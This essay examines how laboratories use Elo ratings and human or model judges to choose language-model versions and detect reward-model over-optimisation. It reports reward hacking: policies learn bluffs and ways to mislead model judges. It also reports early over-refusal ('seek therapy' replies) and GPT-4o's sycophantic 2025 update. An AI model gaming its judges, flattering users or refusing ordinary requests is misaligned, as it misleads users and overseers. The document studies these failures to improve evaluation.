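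Later in 2017 DeepMind dropped the test with AlphaZero, which keeps a single network, updates it continually and always generates games with the latest parameters (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40.

This result shows that a program can reach this level without the test. It doesn't show that dropping the test made the program stronger, because AlphaZero also differed in other ways, such as training on batches twice as large and no longer exploiting the symmetries of the Go board. AlphaGo Zero's learning had been smooth, so its latest version was probably seldom much worse than its best, and the test had little to prevent. In training on human preferences, the latest version is more likely to be much worse than the best because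 of over-optimisation.

A laboratory that uses this test for a language model should allow for two differences. First, human comparisons are often not independent. If the standard error is 26% larger, as in the earlier example, the false-pass rate rises from 2% to about 5%, and the chance that at least one of ten equal versions passes rises to about 41%. Second, a test against only the current best version cannot detect a cycle, and neither can training against the previous version.

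### Selecting prompts by Elo

Several recent methods use Elo ratings to select prompts, the written instructions that tell a model how to do a task. The model's weights stay frozen while another language model rewrites the prompts. These methods include Soft Elo, from Liu, Wang and colleagues' *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026); PrefPO-Elo, a variant tested in Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari's *PrefPO* (2026); and DEEVO, proposed in Nair, Banerjee and colleagues' *Tournament of Prompts* (2025).

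| Method | Judge | What the rating decides | How the final prompt is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Elo | A frozen language model, usually the one that also does the task | Which prompt to revise next | Accuracy on 12 to 30 labelled examples |
| PrefPO-Elo | GPT-5 | Which two prompts to compare next | Pass rate over 20 runs |
| DEEVO | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after a debate | Which prompts survive to the next generation | Highest Elo rating |

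Soft Elo keeps a growing archive of prompts. In each round, it picks a parent prompt at random, favouring those with higher ratings. A language model then writes a revised version, the child, which starts with a rating of 1600. The child competes against its parent and three random members of the archive on the same three examples, which gives 12 verdicts. Each verdict changes the ratings by the usual Elo formula, with a K-factor equal to 32 times the model's average confidence in the words of its previous response.

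Twelve verdicts give only a rough estimate of a child's strength. If a child is really 100 points better than its opponents, all correctly rated at 1600, the updates will raise its rating by roughly 40 points on average, with a random error of about the same size. A 40-point lead makes a prompt only 1.2 times as likely to become the next parent, so choosing parents this way is close to choosing them at random, at least until the ratings have spread out.

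Liu and colleagues compared Soft Elo with GEPA, an existing method that scores prompts on labelled examples. Across 20 combinations of model and task, Soft Elo did better in 12, worse in seven and equally well in one. If the two methods were equally good, Soft Elo would do at least this well about 18% of the time. On HotpotQA, a test of questions that require several facts, Soft Elo scored 59% with the model Qwen3-8B, while GEPA scored 77%. Replacing the judge with either of two other models made no real difference. Three Soft Elo runs on this task with the same K-factor scored 57.6%, 61.2% and 68.4%.

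The paper's larger claim is that its approach matches or beats GEPA in all 20 combinations, but this compares GEPA with the best of six variants in each. If all seven methods were equally good, the best of the six would still beat GEPA in about 17 combinations. The researchers also tried related methods on programs instead of prompts. The most successful variant there still chose parents by the full reward and used the judge only to accept or reject each child, so the evidence for choosing parents by rating is weak.

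Singhal and colleagues tested the rating more directly, by comparing it with random sampling. Their basic method picks two prompts at random, has GPT-5 compare the outputs, and rewrites the losing prompt. PrefPO-Elo always compares the two highest-rated prompts instead. They tried both on 148 tasks with strict instructions, such as a minimum word count, and counted a task as solved only if the final prompt passed automatic checks in all 20 runs. PrefPO-Elo solved 81.1% and random sampling 82.4%, a difference of two tasks. PrefPO-Elo also produced longer prompts, averaging 6.4 times the original length, compared with 4.7 times for random sampling.

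Their explanation is that a single vote per update gives too little information to rank the prompts. The arithmetic supports this, since with 15 comparisons and a pool that grows from two prompts to 17, each prompt takes part in fewer than two comparisons on average.

DEEVO is the only one of these methods that also uses Elo to choose the final prompt. It starts with ten prompts and pairs them at random in each of five generations. Two copies of the judge model debate the outputs for three rounds before a final verdict, and a language model combines each pair of prompts into a new one. New prompts start with a rating of 1000 and get a reserved share of the places in the next generation. The highest-rated prompts fill the rest.

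On ABCD, a set of customer-service dialogues, the resulting prompt reached an accuracy of 83.7%, compared with 77.3% for the next best method. On a set of navigation puzzles, both methods reached about 97%. Nair and colleagues describe Elo as a reliable substitute for accuracy, but its correlation with accuracy was only 0.14 to 0.16, which explains about 2% of the variation in accuracy. The judge seems to have mattered more, since accuracy on ABCD fell to 74.1% when a single verdict replaced the debate. The study never tested another way of selecting prompts in place of the Elo rule, so it cannot separate the effect of the rating from that of the debate.

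It also presents rising Elo ratings as a sign that the prompts were improving. But the ratings would rise even if every prompt were equally good, because winners move above 1000, losers fall below it, and the method then discards the losers.

These accuracy figures are poor evidence about choosing between trained versions of a model, because the methods leave the weights unchanged and no person judged the comparisons that guided them. The methods' statistical problems carry over but are milder. New prompts are quick to produce, so the methods generate many and compare each only a few times, which leaves rating errors of 100 points or more. A new version of a large model can take days to train, so a laboratory has few versions and can run hundreds of comparisons for each. I expect ratings to be more useful there. AlphaGo Zero is the closer precedent because its test promoted trained weights,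 although the rules of Go determine the winner without the errors human judges can make.

A high rating is better evidence for releasing a version than for training it further. The version that wins most comparisons may write a narrower range of replies, which would leave later training less variety to learn from.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose a laboratory compares each of ten equally good versions with the same predecessor 400 times and keeps the one with the highest rating. Each rating has a standard error of about 17.4 points, and because the versions are equally good, the laboratory will pick the one with the most luck. The highest of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, so selection bias makes the winner appear about 1.54 × 17.4, or 27 points, better than it is.

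It grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 15 points for the best of three to 32 for the best of twenty. If the versions really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. For errors with standard deviation σ and true ratings that follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, the real share is τ²/(σ² + τ²). For ten versions with 400 comparisons each, this gives:

| Spread of true ratings (τ) | Winner's measured lead over the average version | Its real lead | Exaggeration |
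|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| 10 points | 31 | 8 | 23 |
| 20 points | 41 | 23 | 18 |
| 40 points | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Keeping the highest-rated version is still the best policy when every rating has the same standard error and nothing else distinguishes the versions, even though the winner's rating is too high. Versions saved within a few steps of each other probably differ little in true strength (a small τ), so their ranking is mostly luck, but picking the wrong one also makes little difference.

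When versions have had unequal numbers of comparisons, the one with the highest rating can be the wrong choice. Suppose the standard deviation of the versions' true ratings, τ, is 20 points. One version is rated 60 points above the average after 50 comparisons, and another 30 points above it after 400. The first rating has a standard error of 49 points, so only 14% of its lead, or about 9 points, is likely to be real. For the second version, 57% of the lead is likely to be real, or about 17 points, so it is the better choice. A laboratory can estimate τ² by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the measured ratings, although ten versions give only a rough figure.

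### Private testing on Arena

The best-known dispute over selection bias concerns Arena's public leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Arena let a few companies test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants in one month before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena, and they say their experience submitting one prompted the study.

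LMArena, the team that runs Arena, rejected the conclusions. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it disputes the claim that testing before release can add more than 100 points to a score and says the numbers in the original plot are unrelated to Arena. The Decoder reports that the team also defended testing before release as a legitimate way to find the variant users like best.

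Luck can raise the top score more when each variant receives fewer votes. If 27 equally good variants each received 3,000 votes, each score would have a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest score would be about 13 points too high. For luck alone to produce a 100-point gain, the standard error would have to be about 50 points, which corresponds to fewer than 50 votes per variant. With 3,000 votes each, a gain that large would therefore have to come mostly from real differences in how much voters liked the variants.

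LMArena's defence is reasonable as a way to choose a variant, but it does not justify publishing only the winning score. That score includes some luck, and readers cannot estimate how much unless they know how many variants the company tried. The part of the lead that isn't luck matters only if customers get the same variant, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that Arena does not guarantee this.

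The study recommends publishing every score permanently and limiting each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. Publication would do more to solve the problem, because under the limit alone a company could still test 27 variants in nine batches and reveal only the best.

### Measuring the chosen version again

A laboratory can avoid this selection bias by collecting fresh comparisons between the chosen version and its predecessor, and reporting only the new result. Luck in the first round has no influence on the second. For ten versions with 400 comparisons each, another 400 for the winner increase the total number of comparisons by 10%. Pooling the two rounds would look more precise, but would keep half of the bias, about 13 points in the example with equal versions.

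A promotion test can require a candidate to win more than 55% of the comparisons in each of two separate rounds. If ten candidates are only as strong as the current version, the chance that at least one passes falls from 18% with one round to about 0.4% with two. A candidate with a true win rate of 60% still passes both rounds about 95% of the time, but one with a true win rate of 55% passes only 23% of the time. Where improvements are usually small, more comparisons per round and a lower threshold would work better.

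The second round loses its value if the laboratory works down the ranking, retesting versions until one does well, because it is then selecting for luck again. The laboratory should decide in advance how many versions it will retest, and report all the results.

The fresh comparisons should also use prompts not used in training, because familiarity can raise a model's results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test drawn from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Laboratories that add their version comparisons to the preference model's training data, as Anthropic did, run a similar risk. They need to set some prompts aside before training begins and use them only for versions they have already chosen.

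## Checking that a higher score means better outputs

A second round of comparisons can show that people prefer the chosen version to its predecessor. A laboratory also needs to know how well the preference model's scores, which it tracks throughout training, predict that preference, because over-optimisation makes them less predictive. It also needs to know whether the outputs people prefer are actually better, since judges can mistakenly prefer worse ones.

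### Predicted ratings against people's choices

The most direct published test is probably Bai and colleagues' 2022 comparison of two sets of Elo ratings for saved model versions, one based on contractors' choices and the other predicted by the preference model. The contractors' ratings rose considerably during training, so higher scores did go with replies that people liked better. But the preference model predicted much larger gains than the contractors' choices showed.

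To find out why, the researchers measured progress in four ways:

| Measurement | Texts | Judge | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged prediction | Held-out prompts, with one new reply from the policy | Preference model | Average score, converted to Elo points |
| Live scores | Contractors' conversations with the versions | Preference model | Average score, converted to Elo points |
| Live choices | The same conversations | Preference model | Elo ratings fitted to its choices |
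| Contractors' choices | The same conversations | Contractors | Elo ratings fitted to their choices |

Each row changes one thing from the row above, so the gap between neighbouring rows shows how much that change matters.

The logged prediction and the live scores differ only in the conversations used. In a held-out prompt, other models wrote the assistant's earlier turns, and the policy adds a single reply. The two versions being tested wrote all of those turns in a live conversation, and the contractor responded to them. This difference explained a significant part of the overestimate.

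Counting wins in the live choices gave nearly the same curve as averaging the live scores, which suggests that the sizes of the score gaps were not misleading. The count also avoids a problem with the average. A preference model's scores are comparable only between replies to the same prompt, but the live scores for different versions come from different conversations. Each live choice compares two replies to the same prompt.

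The live choices and the contractors' choices differ only in the judge, so any gap between them is the preference model's error on the policy's outputs. Bai and colleagues published the results as curves, without a table, so they don't report exactly how much each cause contributes.

A laboratory with only the logged prediction and the contractors' ratings might have blamed the preference model for the whole gap, even though part of the remedy was to train and test on more realistic conversations. The two measurements in between need no extra human work, because the preference model can score conversations the laboratory has already stored.

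### How training finds the preference model's errors

Choosing outputs by a noisy score inevitably overestimates their quality somewhat, because it favours outputs whose scores are too high by chance. The top-rated version looks better than it is for the same reason. These errors exaggerate the gains, but quality can still rise. Quality can fall only if the errors are largest on the outputs that training favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that adds the same constant to every score does no damage.

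Suppose a policy can write three kinds of reply to a prompt. A plain reply has a true quality of 0 and a good one a quality of 2. A bluff, which sounds expert but is wrong, has a quality of −2. The preference model scores the plain and good replies correctly but gives the bluff 3. The starting version writes good replies 10% of the time and bluffs 0.1% of the time. The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β then gives:

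| KL penalty β | Good replies | Bluffs | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 10% | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 45% | 1.2% | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 81% | 6% | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| 0.25 | 65% | 35% | 2.35 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 3.00 | −1.98 |

Quality improves at first because good replies start out much more common than bluffs. As the penalty weakens, the bluffs' higher score outweighs their rarity, and quality collapses while the score keeps rising.

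Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this pattern with a design that many later researchers have copied. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that a large "gold" preference model, instead of people, labels the comparisons used to train a smaller preference model. The researchers then train the policy with the smaller model and score its outputs with both. The gold score typically rises and then falls. Making the smaller model larger and using more comparisons reduce the problem but do not remove it.

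Bai and colleagues used a test that needed neither a gold model nor new human judgements. They split their comparisons from before the weekly rounds into two halves and trained a separate preference model on each. They trained the policy on rewards from one model and used the other only to score the policy's outputs. The two models' scores stayed close until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model that supplied the rewards gave the higher average score, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit errors peculiar to that model. Larger preference models were more robust. Policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly on the largest, which had 52 billion parameters.

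The split finds only some errors. Both halves came from the same contractors, so a weakness the contractors shared would pass into both preference models and raise both scores together. The two scores agreed up to 150,000 samples, but that doesn't prove they were right over that range.

The same project produced a case of over-optimisation that was visible without statistics. Many earlier policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Contractors had picked the more harmful reply in the harmlessness data, so the preference model learned what to avoid but not what a thoughtful answer to a difficult question looks like, and refusing was an easy way to score well. The policy's harmlessness scores reached the upper end of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well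 within the corresponding range. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

### What fresh comparisons repair

In the bluffing example, only about 0.2% of the pairs written by the starting version contain a bluff, so the preference model has almost no evidence about bluffs. At β = 0.25, 58% of pairs contain one. If people recognise the bluffs and vote them down, a retrained preference model can learn to score them near −2.

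Bai and colleagues' weekly rounds relied on this effect. They believed that their preference models became unreliable at high scores because the models had been trained on few replies that good. A policy trained for high scores produces many such replies.

Retraining the preference model also changes the reward. The replies from the policy at β = 0.25 average 2.35 under the old preference model but 0.59 under a corrected one. A chart of average reward would therefore drop sharply even if the policy had not changed. The average can also move because the new model's zero and scale are arbitrary. Only a common measure, such as people's ratings of saved versions, can show whether the new reward trains a better policy than the old one.

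The preference model's accuracy is not a suitable measure for this check. It fell from 74% to 70% and then 67% as the replies improved, but the model had not necessarily become worse at judging. Pairs of good replies tend to have similar scores, and even a perfectly calibrated model would be right less often on such pairs. A score gap of 1.05 predicts 74% agreement, and a gap of 0.71 predicts 67%, so closer pairs could explain the whole decline. Accuracy is not very informative unless preference models are compared on the same test pairs.

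Bai and colleagues therefore tested fresh data by its effect on the policy. Contractors clearly preferred the policy from the weekly rounds to earlier ones, but it was trained using about 20% more comparisons and better settings. For a fairer test, the researchers trained two preference models on equal amounts of helpfulness data, one with about 44,000 comparisons from the initial model and the other with about 15,000 from each of the three sources. They then trained a policy against each with identical settings, and contractors preferred the policy from the mixture. The quantity of data can't explain this preference, but the experiment doesn't separate the contribution of the RLHF-trained versions from that of the best-of-several system, because the mixture contained both.

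*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of iterated RLHF. A gold model with 7 billion parameters simulated the human judges, and the policy had 410 million parameters. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting version passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from that version kept a positive gold score even at that divergence, and the gap between the training score and the gold score had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap remained after the fourth.

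The best results came from pooling the comparisons from every round and restarting the policy from the same point each time, as Anthropic did. Policies that continued from the previous round's final version had trouble recovering from over-optimisation. They over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Averaging the preference models from different rounds worked less well than pooling the data, at least with the smallest models. All the models were small by current standards and no person judged the outputs, so the ranking of the methods is more useful than the exact thresholds.

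### Recent tests with model judges

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes over-optimisation as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. Language-model judges have made over-optimisation much easier to measure, because researchers can rate every saved version of a model with the judge used to train it and again with a different judge.

In their work on creative writing, Raychev and colleagues used a gold judge with 32 billion parameters to rate saved versions of each policy. In one run, a policy with 4 billion parameters learned from a judge of the same size that wrote out its reasoning before choosing. The policy's gold rating climbed to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. The gap implies that the gold judge would prefer stories from the best version to those from the last about 85% of the time. When the training judge wrote out its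 reasoning, larger policies peaked earlier, at around step 320 with 4 billion parameters and step 130 with 8 billion. Smaller policies were still near their best when the recorded run ended.

In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from a written list of criteria. On medical questions, a gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a steeper decline on legal questions, where accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points as the reward rose. The trained model missed 141 questions it had previously answered correctly and corrected only four earlier mistakes. Its answers grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon.

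Early in the legal experiment, between steps 15 and 45, accuracy on a sample of 84 questions dropped from 50% to 33%, although the policy's KL divergence was still below 0.01. This is a reason not to rely on KL divergence as a safety limit, since a small average change can do a lot of harm if it affects the few words that determine the answer.

A judge that scores well on a fixed test can still provide a poor reward signal. Raychev and colleagues saved checkpoints of one reasoning judge during its training. The checkpoint that agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3% agreement. They also found that reasoning judges were more accurate at every size than judges that give only a verdict, but the verdict-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight pairings, by 126 points on average. The two kinds of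 judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports over-optimisation with both scores and pairwise comparisons. The researchers trained judges of up to 14 billion parameters to imitate a gold judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Most policies trained on scores from the verdict-only judges eventually earned the maximum mark of 9 from their own judge, while the gold judge marked them down. Larger judges delayed this decline, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. The researchers then trained a verdict-only judge to compare outputs in pairs and used each output's win rate within its group as the reward. This judge agreed with the gold judge on 90.0% of test pairs, but the policy still over-optimised severely.

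This can easily happen even with a 90% agreement rate, because that rate is an average over ordinary outputs and training changes which outputs the judge sees. In the example with bluffs, the preference model correctly judges 99.9% of the starting version's outputs.

Policies trained with reasoning judges got very high scores from the gold judge, but when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the policies had learned to mislead model judges instead of giving better answers. One such policy also scored about 90% in the creative-writing part of a separate benchmark, judged by GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model. A held-out model judge can therefore share the weakness that the policy exploits, even with different prompts and a different form of judging.

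Raychev and colleagues had another model judge compare stories from their best versions. According to the gold ratings, the versions trained with verdict-only judges should have won about 68% of comparisons in the setting with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 82% in the setting with a 14-billion-parameter judge. They won 17 of 40 and 25 of 40, respectively. The total, 42 of 80, is consistent with no difference. Choosing the best versions by gold rating probably exaggerated the original gaps, but the result also suggests that much of the lead depended on the gold judge's particular preferences.

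As in Dai and colleagues' study, people may agree with model judges on whether a model improved but not on how much. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a trained policy with its starting version. By majority vote, four model judges preferred the trained policy in 63.3% of cases and the starting version in 13.3%. Human majorities preferred the trained policy in 50.7% and the starting version in 8.7%, with far more ties. If ties count as half a win, the model judges' votes give the trained policy a lead of about 191 Elo points, and the human votes give it about 156. If ties are excluded, the human votes give the larger lead, about 306 points compared with 271. The human judges were not experts, and the test was small.

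### What people's preferences miss

Anthropic's researchers and contractors agreed on 63% of about 320 comparisons, which suggests that human judges make mistakes too. If both groups were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each would have picked the better reply about 75% of the time.

Independent mistakes mainly shrink the rating gaps, like any other noise in the judging. If a version writes the better reply in 90% of comparisons, its lead with such judges would be 150 Elo points instead of 382, but it would still be rated higher.

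Mistakes that contractors share are more serious, because more comparisons from the same people only make the wrong result look more certain. Bai and colleagues told contractors that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to check facts. The contractors often preferred replies with links that did not work. A version that invented more links could therefore gain rating points, and a preference model trained on those choices would reward inventing links.

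The preference models had a related weakness. In one test pair, which answered a question about American presidential elections, they strongly favoured a fluent explanation with a false number of electors over an honest reply that admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. Anthropic's researchers had written both replies by hand, so the pair was unlike the models' training data, but it resembles the example of the bluff.

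People can also prefer a version that has become worse at measurable tasks. After RLHF, contractors rated Anthropic's smaller models higher, but the models' accuracy on a range of standard tests fell. The two largest models improved on almost all the tests when given no worked examples. Preference ratings alone would not have shown this difference.

The best-documented recent failure of this kind is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

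The update generally did well in offline evaluations, and a small group of users seemed to like it in A/B tests, which show different versions to different users. Those tests used measures such as thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, the same kind of evidence that goes into an Elo rating. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees said that users preferred this version's replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

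Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the team responsible for the model's behaviour found it too sycophantic and advised against release.

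More votes would not have solved the problem, because users who choose between two replies or click thumbs up or down are judging how a reply reads at that moment. The harm from constant agreement may come weeks later. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it gave too much weight to short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Thumbs ratings were also part of both the training and the tests, so the two shared a weakness.

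### A checking procedure

A check is most informative when it is unlikely to share the reward's errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. A laboratory can arrange these checks for a series of saved versions as follows.

Before the first round, the team reserves some prompts and recruits judges whose choices will never enter the training data. It gives these judges time and instructions to check facts. They should see complete live conversations as well as single replies, since single replies accounted for much of Anthropic's overestimate.

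At regular intervals, the judges compare replies from the newest version with replies from its predecessor and from the starting version. The preference model then scores the same pairs. Suppose it scores the newest version's reply higher in 72% of 400 pairs, while the judges prefer that reply in 60%. The estimated leads are 164 and 70 Elo points, and the prompts cannot explain the difference because both estimates use the same replies. If the model's scores and the judges favor the same reply in 67% of pairs, the standard error of the 12-point difference in win rates is about 2.8 points (more if many pairs come from the same conversation). The preference model is clearly overrating the new version, and the laboratory should collect fresh comparisons and retrain it before training the policy further.

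Model judges can compare outputs between rounds of human evaluation. They should come from a different model family than the one that supplies the rewards, and preferably from more than one developer. A falling rating from any of them is a reason to hold the next human round sooner. Rising ratings from all of them are weaker evidence, as Liu and colleagues' results show.

Longer replies need separate attention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that users tend to favour long answers, that preference models pick up this bias, and that evaluations now widely correct for length. One way to do so is to add a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

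log-odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B) + g × ln(length of A's reply / length of B's reply)

The fit estimates g from the variation in length between pairs. If a new version wins 60% of comparisons, its uncorrected lead is 70 Elo points. If its replies are typically 35% longer and g is 0.8, length accounts for about 42 of those points. The correction can be too large, since a longer reply may be better because it contains more. A sample of comparisons between replies of similar length helps to show whether the correction is too large.

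Some measures should not depend on preference. A program can test whether links work and code runs, and questions with known answers can show whether accuracy is falling. These measures often need fewer test cases than people expect. If a new version's answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 100 of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is only about 1 percentage point. To measure sycophancy, the laboratory can ask the same question with the user's opinion reversed and count how often the model's answer reverses too.

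Someone also has to read the outputs. Liu and colleagues discovered what their policies were doing by inspecting more than 100 of them. Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of the stories from one highly rated version began with the same line. A judge who sees only two stories at a time can easily miss this fault. If a fault occurs in 3% of outputs, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example.

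The lab should decide in advance how large a decline in each measure will stop a release, because people are tempted to explain away the other results when the preference rating is strong. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as hallucination and deception, even when A/B tests look good.
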